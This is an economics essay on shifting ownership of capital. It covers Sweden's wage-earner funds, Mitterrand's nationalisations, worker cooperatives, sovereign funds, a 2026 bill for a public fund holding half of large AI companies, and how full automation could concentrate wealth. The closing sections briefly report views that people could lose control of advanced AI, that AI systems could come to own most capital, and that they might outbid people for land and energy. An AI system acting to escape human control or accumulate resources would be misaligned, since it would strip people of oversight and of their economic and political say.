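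Suppose an owner has 100 in her firm, which she can either take out and spend or invest in a machine that will bring in 110 next year. An ordinary 50 per cent tax on the machine's profit of 10 would cut her return from 10 per cent to 5. If the government instead taxed only the money she takes out of the firm, at the same rate, she would keep 50 by taking out the 100 now, or 55 by investing it and taking out the 110 next year. Her return would still be 10 per cent, so she would have as much reason to invest as she would without the tax, even though the government would take half of whatever she withdrew.

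If the new tax starts only next year, she can take out 100 now tax-free, whereas the machine would leave her with 55, so she won't buy it. Even a 10 per cent tax would put her off, because she would end up with 99.

A democratic government can seldom avoid giving this warning, because a party usually has to campaign for a large reform and get it through parliament, which takes months or years. The government could promise to refund part of the cost of anything firms buy in the meantime. With a refund of 50, the machine would again earn the owner 10 per cent, but only if she believed the promise. She could also move abroad before the tax began, much as Google's founders began cutting ties with California before the vote on Proposition 40.

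Most socialist parties eventually gave up trying to replace private ownership. The German Social Democrats' 1959 programme accepted markets wherever possible and the state where necessary, as History News Network's *From Revolution to Reformism* recounts. According to Klemperer's *The fate of social democracy*, Przeworski sees such choices as a product of the constraints these parties faced. Przeworski's *Social Democracy as a Historical Phenomenon* (1980) also called social democracy the only force on the left with an extensive record of reforms in workers' favour.

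### Sweden's plan to pay unions in shares

The most ambitious attempt to change ownership in a rich democracy came from Sweden's unions. They had long demanded the same pay for the same work at every firm, which held down wages at the most profitable firms and raised their owners' profits. The main union federation asked the economist Rudolf Meidner for a remedy, and in 1976 its congress adopted his plan. Under it, larger companies would issue new shares each year, worth 20 per cent of their profits, to funds that the unions controlled.

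The companies would keep the cash, so they could go on investing, and workers wouldn't have to give up any pay. The plan might therefore have avoided the valley of transition.

If a company's profits are 10 per cent of the value of its shares, the new shares are worth 2 per cent of that value each year. After *t* years, the funds own

1 − 1/1.02^*t*

of the company. That comes to 18 per cent after ten years, 33 per cent after twenty and 50 per cent after thirty-five. If profits are 20 per cent of the value of the shares, the funds reach half in about 18 years, and if profits are 5 per cent, they need about 70. Control could come much sooner than majority ownership. The funds would hold a quarter of the shares after about 15 years in the first case, which is often enough to control a company whose other shareholders are scattered.

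A slow transfer like this still costs the existing owners a great deal. Suppose a share pays a yearly dividend of 4 that grows by 6 per cent a year, and investors want a return of 10 per cent. They will pay 4/(0.10 − 0.06), or 100, for it. Under Meidner's plan, the fraction of the company that each old share represents would shrink by about 2 per cent a year. Its dividend would therefore grow by only about 4 per cent a year, and its price would drop to 4/(0.10 − 0.04), or about 67. Owners would lose about a third of the value of their shares as soon as investors were sure the plan would go ahead.

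Swedish employers fought the plan for wage-earner funds for years. The Social Democrats, who had governed for most of the previous 44 years, lost the election of September 1976, though a dispute over nuclear power probably hurt them at least as much as the plan did. They returned to office in 1982 with a much weaker version. In October 1983, about 75,000 people marched against it in Stockholm. When parliament passed it that December, a journalist photographed the finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, writing a rude verse about the funds at his desk.

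The law replaced the compulsory share issues with a tax on high profits and a small payroll charge. Five regional funds used the money to buy shares on the stock market. None could hold more than 8 per cent of the votes in a listed company, and payments into them were to stop in 1990. The funds ended up with a few per cent of Sweden's listed shares. A conservative-led government that took office in 1991 abolished them, and much of the money went to research foundations.

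The plan's defeat is good evidence that owners will resist even a gradual transfer. But most Swedish voters didn't own large companies, and by the early 1980s many more people opposed the funds than supported them in polls. Meidner had deliberately given workers no individual shares, so they could expect more influence for their unions but no money. The Swedish case doesn't show what happens to investment when a government actually takes over ownership this way. The funds that were created were too small to frighten investors, and share prices rose strongly in the 1980s.

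### France's year of nationalisation

François Mitterrand won the French presidency in May 1981 after campaigning to nationalise large companies. Share prices in Paris fell sharply, and the new government tightened its limits on moving money abroad. The Constitutional Council blocked the first version of the nationalisation law, partly because it offered shareholders too little compensation. After revising the law, the government took over five big industrial groups, two finance companies and 36 banks in February 1982. It paid shareholders roughly 40 billion francs, a little over 1 per cent of the country's yearly output. State firms then employed about a quarter of France's industrial workers, and state banks held around nine-tenths of deposits.

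The government also raised pensions and the minimum wage and hired more public employees, while most other rich countries were holding spending down. French households bought more imports, and the trade deficit grew. The government devalued the franc three times in eighteen months. In March 1983 it raised taxes and cut spending to keep the franc in the European exchange-rate system.

In this U-turn, Mitterrand's government gave up its spending programme but kept the companies it had nationalised. France's immediate problem was that it had to borrow foreign currency to pay for imports, and a government that had nationalised nothing would have had the same problem after a similar spending boom. The case is stronger evidence about stimulus in one country than about ownership, although many accounts treat it as proof that investors can stop an elected government from taking over companies.

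France's nationalisations under Mitterrand show how little can change when the state becomes the owner. His ministers soon told the managers of the nationalised groups to make a profit, and in 1984 the government planned to cut some 20,000 jobs in the state-owned steel industry. The right won the 1986 parliamentary election and began to sell the companies, and a later Socialist-led government sold more of them.

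Nationalisation by an elected government can last for decades. After 1945, Britain's Labour government took over coal, the railways, gas, electricity and steel, which together made up about a fifth of the economy. Conservative governments sold most of the steel industry back within a few years, but they sold gas only in 1986, and electricity, coal and the railways in the 1990s. Coal and the railways had been doing badly for decades before Labour took them over, so their owners had less to lose than shareholders in a thriving company would have.

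### Firms that belong to their workers

The workers who own a cooperative usually have one vote each. Governments can encourage cooperatives without taking anything from anyone, so this route largely avoids both of Przeworski's obstacles. Since 1985, for example, Italian law has helped workers use their unemployment benefits to buy a failing employer.

Economists have long suspected that cooperatives hire too few people. Suppose a bakery with ten members has 800 a week to share, so each gets 80. An eleventh baker would add 75 but lower everyone's pay to about 79.50. Members who care only about their own pay will turn her away, even if she has no job. An investor who owned the bakery and paid bakers 50 would hire her, because she would add more than her wage.

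Worker cooperatives may also invest too little. If members can't take any of the firm's capital with them, a baker who plans to leave in five years gets nothing from a new oven after she leaves. At 5 per cent interest, an oven that costs 100 has to bring in about 23 a year to be worth it for her. An investor who can hold or sell her shares needs only about 8 a year if the oven lasts twenty years.

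Yugoslavia ran most of its industry in roughly this way. From 1950 elected workers' councils had a say in how firms were run, and after the mid-1960s the firms sold mainly at market prices. Workers shared their firm's income but couldn't sell their stake in it. The economy grew quickly until the late 1970s, but unemployment was high even with hundreds of thousands of Yugoslavs working abroad. This fits the theory, but it is not a clear test because Yugoslavia also had one-party rule, local officials interfered in hiring and lending, and banks kept failing firms alive.

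The Mondragon group in Spain's Basque Country found a way round the investment problem. It began in 1956 and now employs around 70,000 people. A new member pays in about €15,000, often in instalments, and the cooperative adds part of its profits to her personal account. She can withdraw the money when she leaves or retires, so she benefits from investments that pay off later. The group also set up its own bank to finance new cooperatives. In 2013 its best-known company, the appliance maker Fagor, went bankrupt, and other cooperatives in the group took on many of its members. Mondragon's foreign subsidiaries mostly employ wage workers who have no vote.

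Cooperatives seem to survive at least as well as other firms. Burdín (2014) found that worker-managed firms in Uruguay were 29 per cent less likely to close in a given year than comparable conventional firms. Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi (2006) found that Italian cooperatives paid about 14 per cent less than other firms, but that their pay varied more and their employment varied less. When business is bad, members apparently accept lower pay to keep their jobs. Uruguay's cooperatives may have attracted unusually committed people, so their higher survival rate could be partly due to their members rather than to worker ownership.

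If cooperatives survive well, they must be rare mainly because so few people start them. Most workers have little to invest. Those with savings would put them into the firm that pays their wages, and could lose their savings and their job at once. An investor can spread the same money over hundreds of companies. Someone with a good business idea also has a strong reason to start an ordinary company. If she sells it for £10 million, she may keep most of the money, whereas in a cooperative with fifty equal members her share would be £200,000.

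A government could lend to new cooperatives on easy terms or give workers the first right to buy a firm whose owner retires. Neither policy would force an investor to give up anything. But this route would be slow, because new cooperatives would take many decades to replace existing companies.

### Public funds in Norway and Alaska

A government can also become an owner by buying shares. Norway set up a fund for its oil revenue in 1990. According to Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, the fund now holds more than $2 trillion, or over $390,000 per citizen. It owns more than 2 per cent of all European shares. Norwegian governments aim to spend about 3 per cent of the fund a year, or nearly $12,000 per citizen, through the ordinary budget.

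Norway's oil fund invests only abroad and may own at most 10 per cent of a listed company's voting shares. It votes at shareholder meetings and refuses to hold some companies, such as tobacco producers, but it doesn't run any company. Norway could build the fund without a fight over ownership because the state already controlled the oil. To build a similar fund, a country without such a windfall has to raise taxes, borrow, or take shares from their existing owners.

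Alaska puts part of its oil revenue into a similar fund and has sent residents a yearly cheque since 1982. Each Alaskan got $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, according to figures in the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) found that the cheques had no clear effect on how many Alaskans had jobs, though more worked part-time. A dividend of this size redistributes some income from capital, but almost everybody still needs a wage.

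### American proposals for AI companies

In 2026 American politicians and AI companies began to discuss a public fund that would own part of the AI industry. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the largest proposal on 18 June. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from large AI models, AI data centres, the computing equipment in them, or advanced robotics. Each company would have to issue enough new shares to a public fund to give it half of the total, which would halve the portion of the company that each existing share represents.

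Sanders's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, gives the fund's expected size as $7 trillion. The fund could pay out 5 per cent of its value each year, minus running costs. That would be about $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American if all of it went on cheques. But the bill bars any payment that would require the fund to sell its shares. To cover the full payout, the companies would have to pay dividends of about $700 billion a year, half of it to the fund. Many of them now pay little or nothing because they are spending so much on growth. Large American technology companies put roughly $420 billion into AI infrastructure in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

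The bill would also make it expensive to raise money by selling shares, because a company would have to give the fund one free share for each new share it sold. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion, half of which belongs to the fund, and it raises $1 billion from new investors for a project worth exactly what it costs. The company would then be worth $11 billion. The fund would own $5.5 billion of it and the new investors $1 billion, leaving the old private shareholders with $4.5 billion instead of $5 billion. Those shareholders would gain only if each dollar raised created more than two dollars of value. A company could avoid the problem by borrowing or reinvesting profits, but young companies often can't do either.

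Start-ups would face a lasting version of the problem that Przeworski and Wallerstein described. For a company that is already large, the transfer happens once, and after that the fund bears half the cost of whatever the company pays for out of profits. But an investor who puts $100 million into a start-up knows that half her stake will go to the fund if the company's receipts pass $200 million. Even if her stake grows to $150 million, she ends up with $75 million. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* warns that the threshold would probably apply to firms well beyond the industry's leaders.

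The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. BillTrack50 (2026) lists one sponsor and no action since the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee on the day it was introduced. In *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, Mollenkamp judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it by early January 2027, though Sanders could introduce it again. The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge such a law as unconstitutional.

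The idea has support well beyond the left. President Trump said in June that the public should become a partner in AI, as Lichtenberg reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). In early July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake and wanted other AI companies to do the same. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary. At the end of August the Congressional Research Service wrote that, as of July, nobody had published details of the White House's discussions.

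A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would be worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation, or about $125 for each American, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). If a fund paid out 5 per cent of the stake's value a year, as under Sanders's bill, each person would get about $6 a year. Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt. OpenAI may also have had a more immediate reason to please the government, which was then deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models.

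The American government already owns shares in other companies. In 2025 it paid $8.9 billion for about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, and by July 2026 the stake was worth roughly five times as much. It has announced similar deals with more than two dozen companies, according to *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026). A Republican government has made public ownership of shares more normal in the United States than it had been for decades. The Intel purchase relied on an existing law, but a deal with the AI companies would probably need an act of Congress.

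### A new owner or a new aim

If a town council buys half of a bakery and leaves the manager alone, the council gets half the profit. The bakery still hires, fires and sets prices to make as much money as it can, so neither the customers nor the bakers will notice any difference. Norway's fund works like this, and so would OpenAI's proposal unless the government also got a say in running the company.

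Sanders's bill goes further by requiring the fund's representatives on company boards to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so even where it hurt profits, and shareholders couldn't sue them for it. Wilkins and Tucker think this kind of influence over companies matters more than the money, because a few AI companies are making decisions that affect everybody. But with exactly half the votes, the fund couldn't outvote the private shareholders if they voted together, so it would be better at blocking decisions than making them.

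A public stake can also make a government more protective of profits. A finance minister who relies on dividends from AI companies has a reason to oppose rules that would reduce those dividends, and so do voters who receive a share of them. Zuckerman suspects the companies are interested in a fund partly because it could shield them from regulation and competition. The danger is smaller for Norway's fund, which holds small stakes in thousands of foreign companies, than for a fund that held half of a single domestic industry.

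Norway, Alaska and OpenAI's offer all count as reforms under the test of system change. Meidner's original plan would have changed the system if it had run for several decades, because unions would have come to own most of Sweden's large companies. People would still have worked for wages, and firms would still have sold at market prices. Sanders's bill would change who owns one industry, AI, so its wider effect would depend on how much of the economy that industry took over. Eight large companies involved in AI already make up more than 40 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of leading American shares. If companies like these came to earn most of the country's profits, a law that covered only AI could change who owned most of the country's capital.

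## What full automation would change

Wage labour is one of the four parts of a profit-based economy, so machines that could do nearly all work would change the system even if every law stayed the same. Investors might still own the firms and sell at market prices, but most people could no longer make a living from wages. The owners' share of income would depend on how well machines can replace people, and whether they could keep it would depend on governments.

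### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution is a number that shows how easily capital can replace labour in production. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 2 per cent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. If it stays constant while capital per worker grows by a factor of *m*, the ratio of capital income to labour income changes by a factor of

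*m*^(1 − 1/*σ*),

where *σ* is the elasticity.

Suppose owners of capital get a third of all income, so they get 1 for every 2 that workers get, and capital per worker then grows tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is −1, so owners get 0.1 for every 2, or about 5 per cent of income. With an elasticity of 2, the exponent is 0.5, so they get about 3.16 for every 2, or 61 per cent.

| Elasticity | Capital share afterwards | Wages, compared with before | Total income from capital, compared with before |
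|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 per cent | 2.0 times | 0.2 times |
| 1 | 33 per cent | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 2 | 61 per cent | 1.7 times | 5.4 times |

Wages rise in every row because each worker has more equipment. In the first row, owners have ten times as much capital but earn only a fifth as much from it, because there aren't enough workers to use it well. The table assumes that technology stays the same, but an invention that lets machines take over workers' tasks can lower wages directly.

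### Why Piketty may have been wrong about the past

Piketty expected capital's share of income to rise as the rich accumulated more capital, which requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above 1. In December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that he was probably wrong about the past but would be right once machines could replace workers.

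The capital share in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 per cent, even though capital per worker has grown enormously. Trammell and Patel also cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, in which Knoblach and colleagues found that capital doesn't easily replace labour in the United States. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker have tended to have smaller capital shares.

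The direction of invention also suggests that labour has been the scarce input. If a firm had a hundred workers and a thousand robots that did the same job, making the robots 1 per cent more efficient would be worth ten times as much as doing the same for the workers. In practice, inventors have mostly tried to save labour.

Piketty's main evidence came from Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when they had less capital relative to output than before or since. Capital's share of income also dipped, whereas an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor below 1 predicts a rise. But Matthew Rognlie found that capital and its share moved in opposite directions once he excluded housing and accounted for depreciation and changing prices.

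Together, these findings are good evidence that the elasticity has been below 1. They are much weaker evidence about the future, because the elasticity depends on what machines can do. Unlike a hammer, a robot that can build and repair other robots doesn't need a worker.

### An economy that runs on capital

Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that capital is plentiful and machines can supply every good and service, or something close to it. People might still work, and wages might even be high. Trammell and Patel don't predict when this will happen, but they cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers that implies a median date just after 2100 and a one-in-four chance by 2058. These dates are probably too late, because the survey predates much of the recent progress in AI.

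If nearly all income came from capital, incomes would be about as unequal as the ownership of capital. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient of American wealth at 0.75, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 for income, depending on how taxes and benefits are treated. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The income Gini would probably rise above 0.75, because poorer families hold much of their wealth in their homes, and ordinary houses don't help build robots. Company shares would gain more, and their Gini is at least 0.9, since the richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of the shares that households hold and the poorer half own 1 per cent.

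Differences in saving would then matter more than they do now. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes, and one reinvests 90 per cent of its return while the other reinvests 80 per cent. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, the first family is 27 per cent richer than the second after fifty years. If it earns 30 per cent, as it might when robots can quickly build more robots, the first family is more than three times as rich as the second.

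Large investors would probably also keep earning higher returns than small ones, partly because many AI companies are private. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now, according to Trammell and Patel. They attribute the increase mainly to the growing importance of technology and other assets that outsiders find hard to value. But AI might narrow the gap between large and small investors by making such assets cheap to assess.

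Today, founders with new ideas regularly become richer than people with older fortunes. That would stop if AI systems produced the ideas, because whoever owned the AI would also own the new companies. Inheritance would matter far more, since young people couldn't build up savings from wages. An heir who spent the family fortune would have no way to earn it back. Rich families could guard against this with trusts that pay out slowly, and AI might make those trusts harder to break.

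Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up with rich ones. They have often grown quickly by importing machines that made their workers more productive, but this would give them no advantage if production didn't need workers.

### Whether the labour share would fall to nothing

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could considerably raise capital's share of income, but thinks it would reach 100 per cent only under extreme assumptions. Either people would have to be worse than machines at everything, even relative to cost, or capital would have to keep accumulating forever.

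With an elasticity of 2, the capital share in the earlier example reaches 80 per cent only after capital per worker has grown 64-fold. By then wages have more than tripled. Capital will grow that much, or more, only if buying another machine remains worthwhile.

When the elasticity is above 1, the return on capital falls towards a minimum instead of zero. In this example the minimum is a third of the starting return. Accumulation continues forever only if the minimum exceeds the return investors need. Fast progress in AI raises that required return, because new machines soon make old ones obsolete. Albrecht suggests that AI hardware might lose 30 per cent of its value each year. If investors also want 3 per cent for waiting, a machine has to earn 33 per cent a year, however many machines already exist.

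Nobody knows whether automated factories could reach that threshold. Better technology would keep raising their output, but shortages of land, energy or materials would lower the return. Albrecht makes a good case that a labour share of zero is far from certain. But if capital took 80 per cent of income, people who own no capital would still receive a much smaller share than they do now.

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson doubts that human work would lose its value. In 1810, about 81 per cent of Americans worked in farming. Two centuries later, 1 per cent did, and the rest worked elsewhere, many in jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. He expects people to keep wanting art, company and entertainment from other people, and to value human work more once machine-made versions are everywhere.

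The earlier formula also applies to what people buy. Suppose machine-made goods make up 90 per cent of spending and human services 10 per cent, and the supply of machine-made goods grows tenfold while the supply of human services stays the same. If people treat the two as poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, human services rise to 53 per cent of spending. If the elasticity is 2, they fall to about 3 per cent. Thompson is in effect predicting the first case. Live music and friendship may fit it, but many customers don't care whether a person or a machine does their accounts. The history of farming is also weaker evidence for his view than it seems, because former farm workers moved into jobs that machines couldn't yet do.

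### The labour share today

American workers' share of income fell to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). It was 63.9 per cent at the start of 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026). FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows that the share in the third quarter was 1.6 per cent lower than a year earlier, a fall of just under one percentage point.

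AI can't have caused most of this decline. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that workers' share of national income had already been mostly between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. GDN Online lists weaker unions and the movement of factory jobs abroad among the longer-term causes. The economist Gregory Daco thinks recent productivity gains also predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that AI had so far displaced relatively few workers (Reuters, 2026, *Fed's Barr*).

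Labor's falling share of income also doesn't show that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor has risen above 1, because weaker unions could lower labor's share at any elasticity. It would be stronger evidence if capital per worker grew very quickly, the return on capital stayed high, and economic growth kept accelerating.

Workers can also receive a smaller share of income and still earn more. If output per worker doubles while the labour share falls from 60 to 45 per cent, the average wage rises by half. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation in the United States would lower the labour share and raise average wages, although pay could fall in some industries.

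Who gains from AI will also depend on competition between AI companies. According to Reuters, Barr thinks AI could become a cheap commodity that helps small businesses, or could enrich the owners of a few dominant firms. The railways are an encouraging precedent, since most of the gains went to people who shipped goods rather than to railway owners. But under full automation, the customers who gain most might be other owners of capital.

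### Who would pay a tax on capital

Trammell and Patel conclude that a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. The tax would have to be worldwide because a robot factory that needs no skilled workers could be built almost anywhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and the first raises its tax, so she puts all her new investment in the second. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, she will have twice as much capital in the second country as in the first after about eight years. If it earns 100 per cent, this will take less than a year.

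One proposal is to tax large inheritances in particular. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing inheritances discourages saving less than taxing the living does. A tax on land and natural resources wouldn't discourage saving or drive investment abroad, but these resources earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income. A flat tax on consumption wouldn't discourage saving either, but it would let ownership keep becoming more concentrated.

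Albrecht objects that as long as wages still matter, a tax on capital would end up falling on workers. In his model, savers invest only if they get a certain return after tax. Suppose that return is 5 per cent, machines never wear out, owners get 60 per cent of income, and the elasticity is 2. With a 20 per cent tax, capital has to earn 6.25 per cent before tax, so people invest less until capital is scarce enough to earn that much. Firms then have 62 per cent less capital, and wages are 23 per cent lower. Even if workers received all the revenue, they would be 9 per cent worse off than without the tax.

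The loss is much smaller if machines lose value quickly and the government taxes only what they earn after depreciation. If they lose 30 per cent of their value a year, the tax raises the return a firm needs on a machine from 35 per cent to 36.25 per cent. Wages then fall by about 5 per cent, and the tax revenue almost makes up for the fall. The rapid obsolescence that Albrecht expects therefore weakens his case against the tax.

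His model also assumes that people save only for the return. But some rich people accumulate wealth for status or power, and might keep doing so at a lower return. They would then bear more of the tax themselves. After full automation, people would earn little in wages, so the tax could not reduce wages much. Its main drawback would then be slower growth, which Trammell and Patel accept in order to limit inequality.

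Later research considers taxing AI separately from other capital, for example through a "token tax" on the text and other data that AI models process. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that such a tax becomes worthwhile when office workers and professionals start to consider manual jobs. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that, in the short run, a tax on AI can reduce inequality more than a general capital tax, because AI ownership is more unequal. Spending the revenue on equal payments to everybody reduces inequality more than spending it on wage subsidies, while using a capital tax to subsidise AI increases inequality.

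### Strikes, taxes and soldiers

All these proposals need a government that wants to tax the owners of capital. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and economies serve people fairly well largely because they depend on human work. As AI replaced that work, people could gradually lose their influence without any AI system rebelling. Firms and states would be under pressure to hand more decisions to AI, because those that held back would fall behind.

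A strike is powerful because it stops production. If workers produce everything a company sells, the company loses all its sales during a strike, but if machines produce 95 per cent, it loses only 5 per cent.

Taxes on wages give a government a reason to care whether its people are healthy, educated and employed. If the United States taxed all income at the same rate, workers would provide a little over half of the revenue, which is labour's current share of income. If that share fell to 5 per cent, workers would provide only 5 per cent of the revenue, and the government would depend almost entirely on the owners of machines for the rest.

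Rulers also need soldiers and police who will obey them. In February 1917, soldiers in Petrograd refused to keep shooting at crowds and joined them, and the tsar lost his throne within days. A ruler with an automated army might not face such a refusal. AI could also help a government identify protesters and stop them before they gathered.

Full automation would remove the threat of revolt that led elites to share power in Acemoglu and Robinson's model of voting reform. If the poor could never revolt, the rich in that model would have no reason to offer them anything. People in today's democracies start from a better position because they already have the vote. But the American South shows that people can lose the vote when they have little other power to defend it.

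Countries that live off oil give some idea of what might happen. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, warns that governments funded by AI would neglect their citizens, and urges governments to pass such taxes before they lose the incentive. It says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi Arabia gives its citizens generous benefits but hardly any say in national politics. A government that doesn't need its people's work may therefore still look after them, but they can't easily make it do so.

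Norway has remained democratic despite its oil wealth, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. But Norway is an incomplete test of what full automation would change, because Norwegians' work and taxes still pay for most of what their government does.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people live comfortably on benefits or investments but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the more extreme one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford basic necessities. The second outcome requires a much more complete failure of government.

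Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. Voters could tax capital heavily without worrying that people would stop working hard, and many already consider inherited wealth less deserved than wages. They also suggest that ordinary people could keep some power because they could still cause destruction. In a reply beneath the essay, a member of the *Gradual Disempowerment* team objected that weapons such as engineered viruses threaten people far more than they threaten machines. A government might also respond to such threats by controlling its people more tightly. The objection seems right, and threatening destruction would probably be a poor substitute for being able to strike.

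Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for treating people as onlookers. The feedback loops it describes all make matters worse, and none includes people who notice what is happening and organise to stop it. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, and to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. The people whose jobs are at risk this time include many skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He expects conflict between groups that depend on the AI industry and groups that lose from it, perhaps well before machines can do all work.

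The Luddites show that people resist, but they lost after the British government sent thousands of troops against them. Modern opponents of AI can vote, and Reuters reports that the American midterm elections of November 2026 turned partly on a backlash against the rapid building of AI infrastructure. Such resistance has the best chance while employers and governments still need people's work. Jedlička is right that a smooth slide into powerlessness is unlikely, but his argument gives little reason to expect resistance to win.

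### Lock-in or the end of property rights

Trammell and Patel forecast that, without heavy taxes, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest when machines replace human workers, or to their heirs. Among them, those who save the most and take enough risk to grow their wealth without going bankrupt will become the richest. Wars, revolutions and extravagant heirs broke up many earlier fortunes, but AI might make the world more stable and help people control, after their deaths, how their descendants use the money. Wealth would then stay in the same families, even though the end of wage labour had changed the economic system.

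This forecast assumes that states will enforce the owners' claims for centuries, even though most people own almost nothing. States might do so because the owners control the government, or because each country fears that capital will leave if it raises taxes.

Thompson finds it odd to assume that AI could do everything yet remain under human control, with property law much as it was in 2025. He thinks it more realistic that people would lose control of such AI. A member of Kulveit's team, replying to Trammell and Patel, similarly expects AI systems to end up owning most capital because they would understand new kinds of assets better than people do. In that case, even the descendants of today's billionaires would own very little.

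Human rulers could also seize property. Elected governments today hesitate to take over companies partly because they need private investors to keep the economy running. If AI systems chose the investments and ran the factories, a government could seize the owners' shares without losing anyone whose skills it needed. A ruler who also had an obedient robot army might need neither shareholders nor workers. Trammell and Patel note that the state could own all capital while AI-run firms continued to compete and use prices.

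Russia shows how little protection wealth gives against a state that controls the police and the courts. In 2003 the government arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the country's richest man, and a state-owned company later took over most of his oil business. The forecast that private property will break down depends on rulers becoming independent of owners in this way, voters forcing rulers to act, or people losing control of the AI.

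States may well respond to automation differently. Jedlička expects the European Union, with its stronger tradition of protecting workers, to handle it differently from the United States or China. But Trammell and Patel warn that the country that attracts the most capital could soon outgrow all the others combined. It might then be strong enough to threaten countries that tried to tax or punish it, so one country's decision to protect its largest owners could limit what voters elsewhere can choose.
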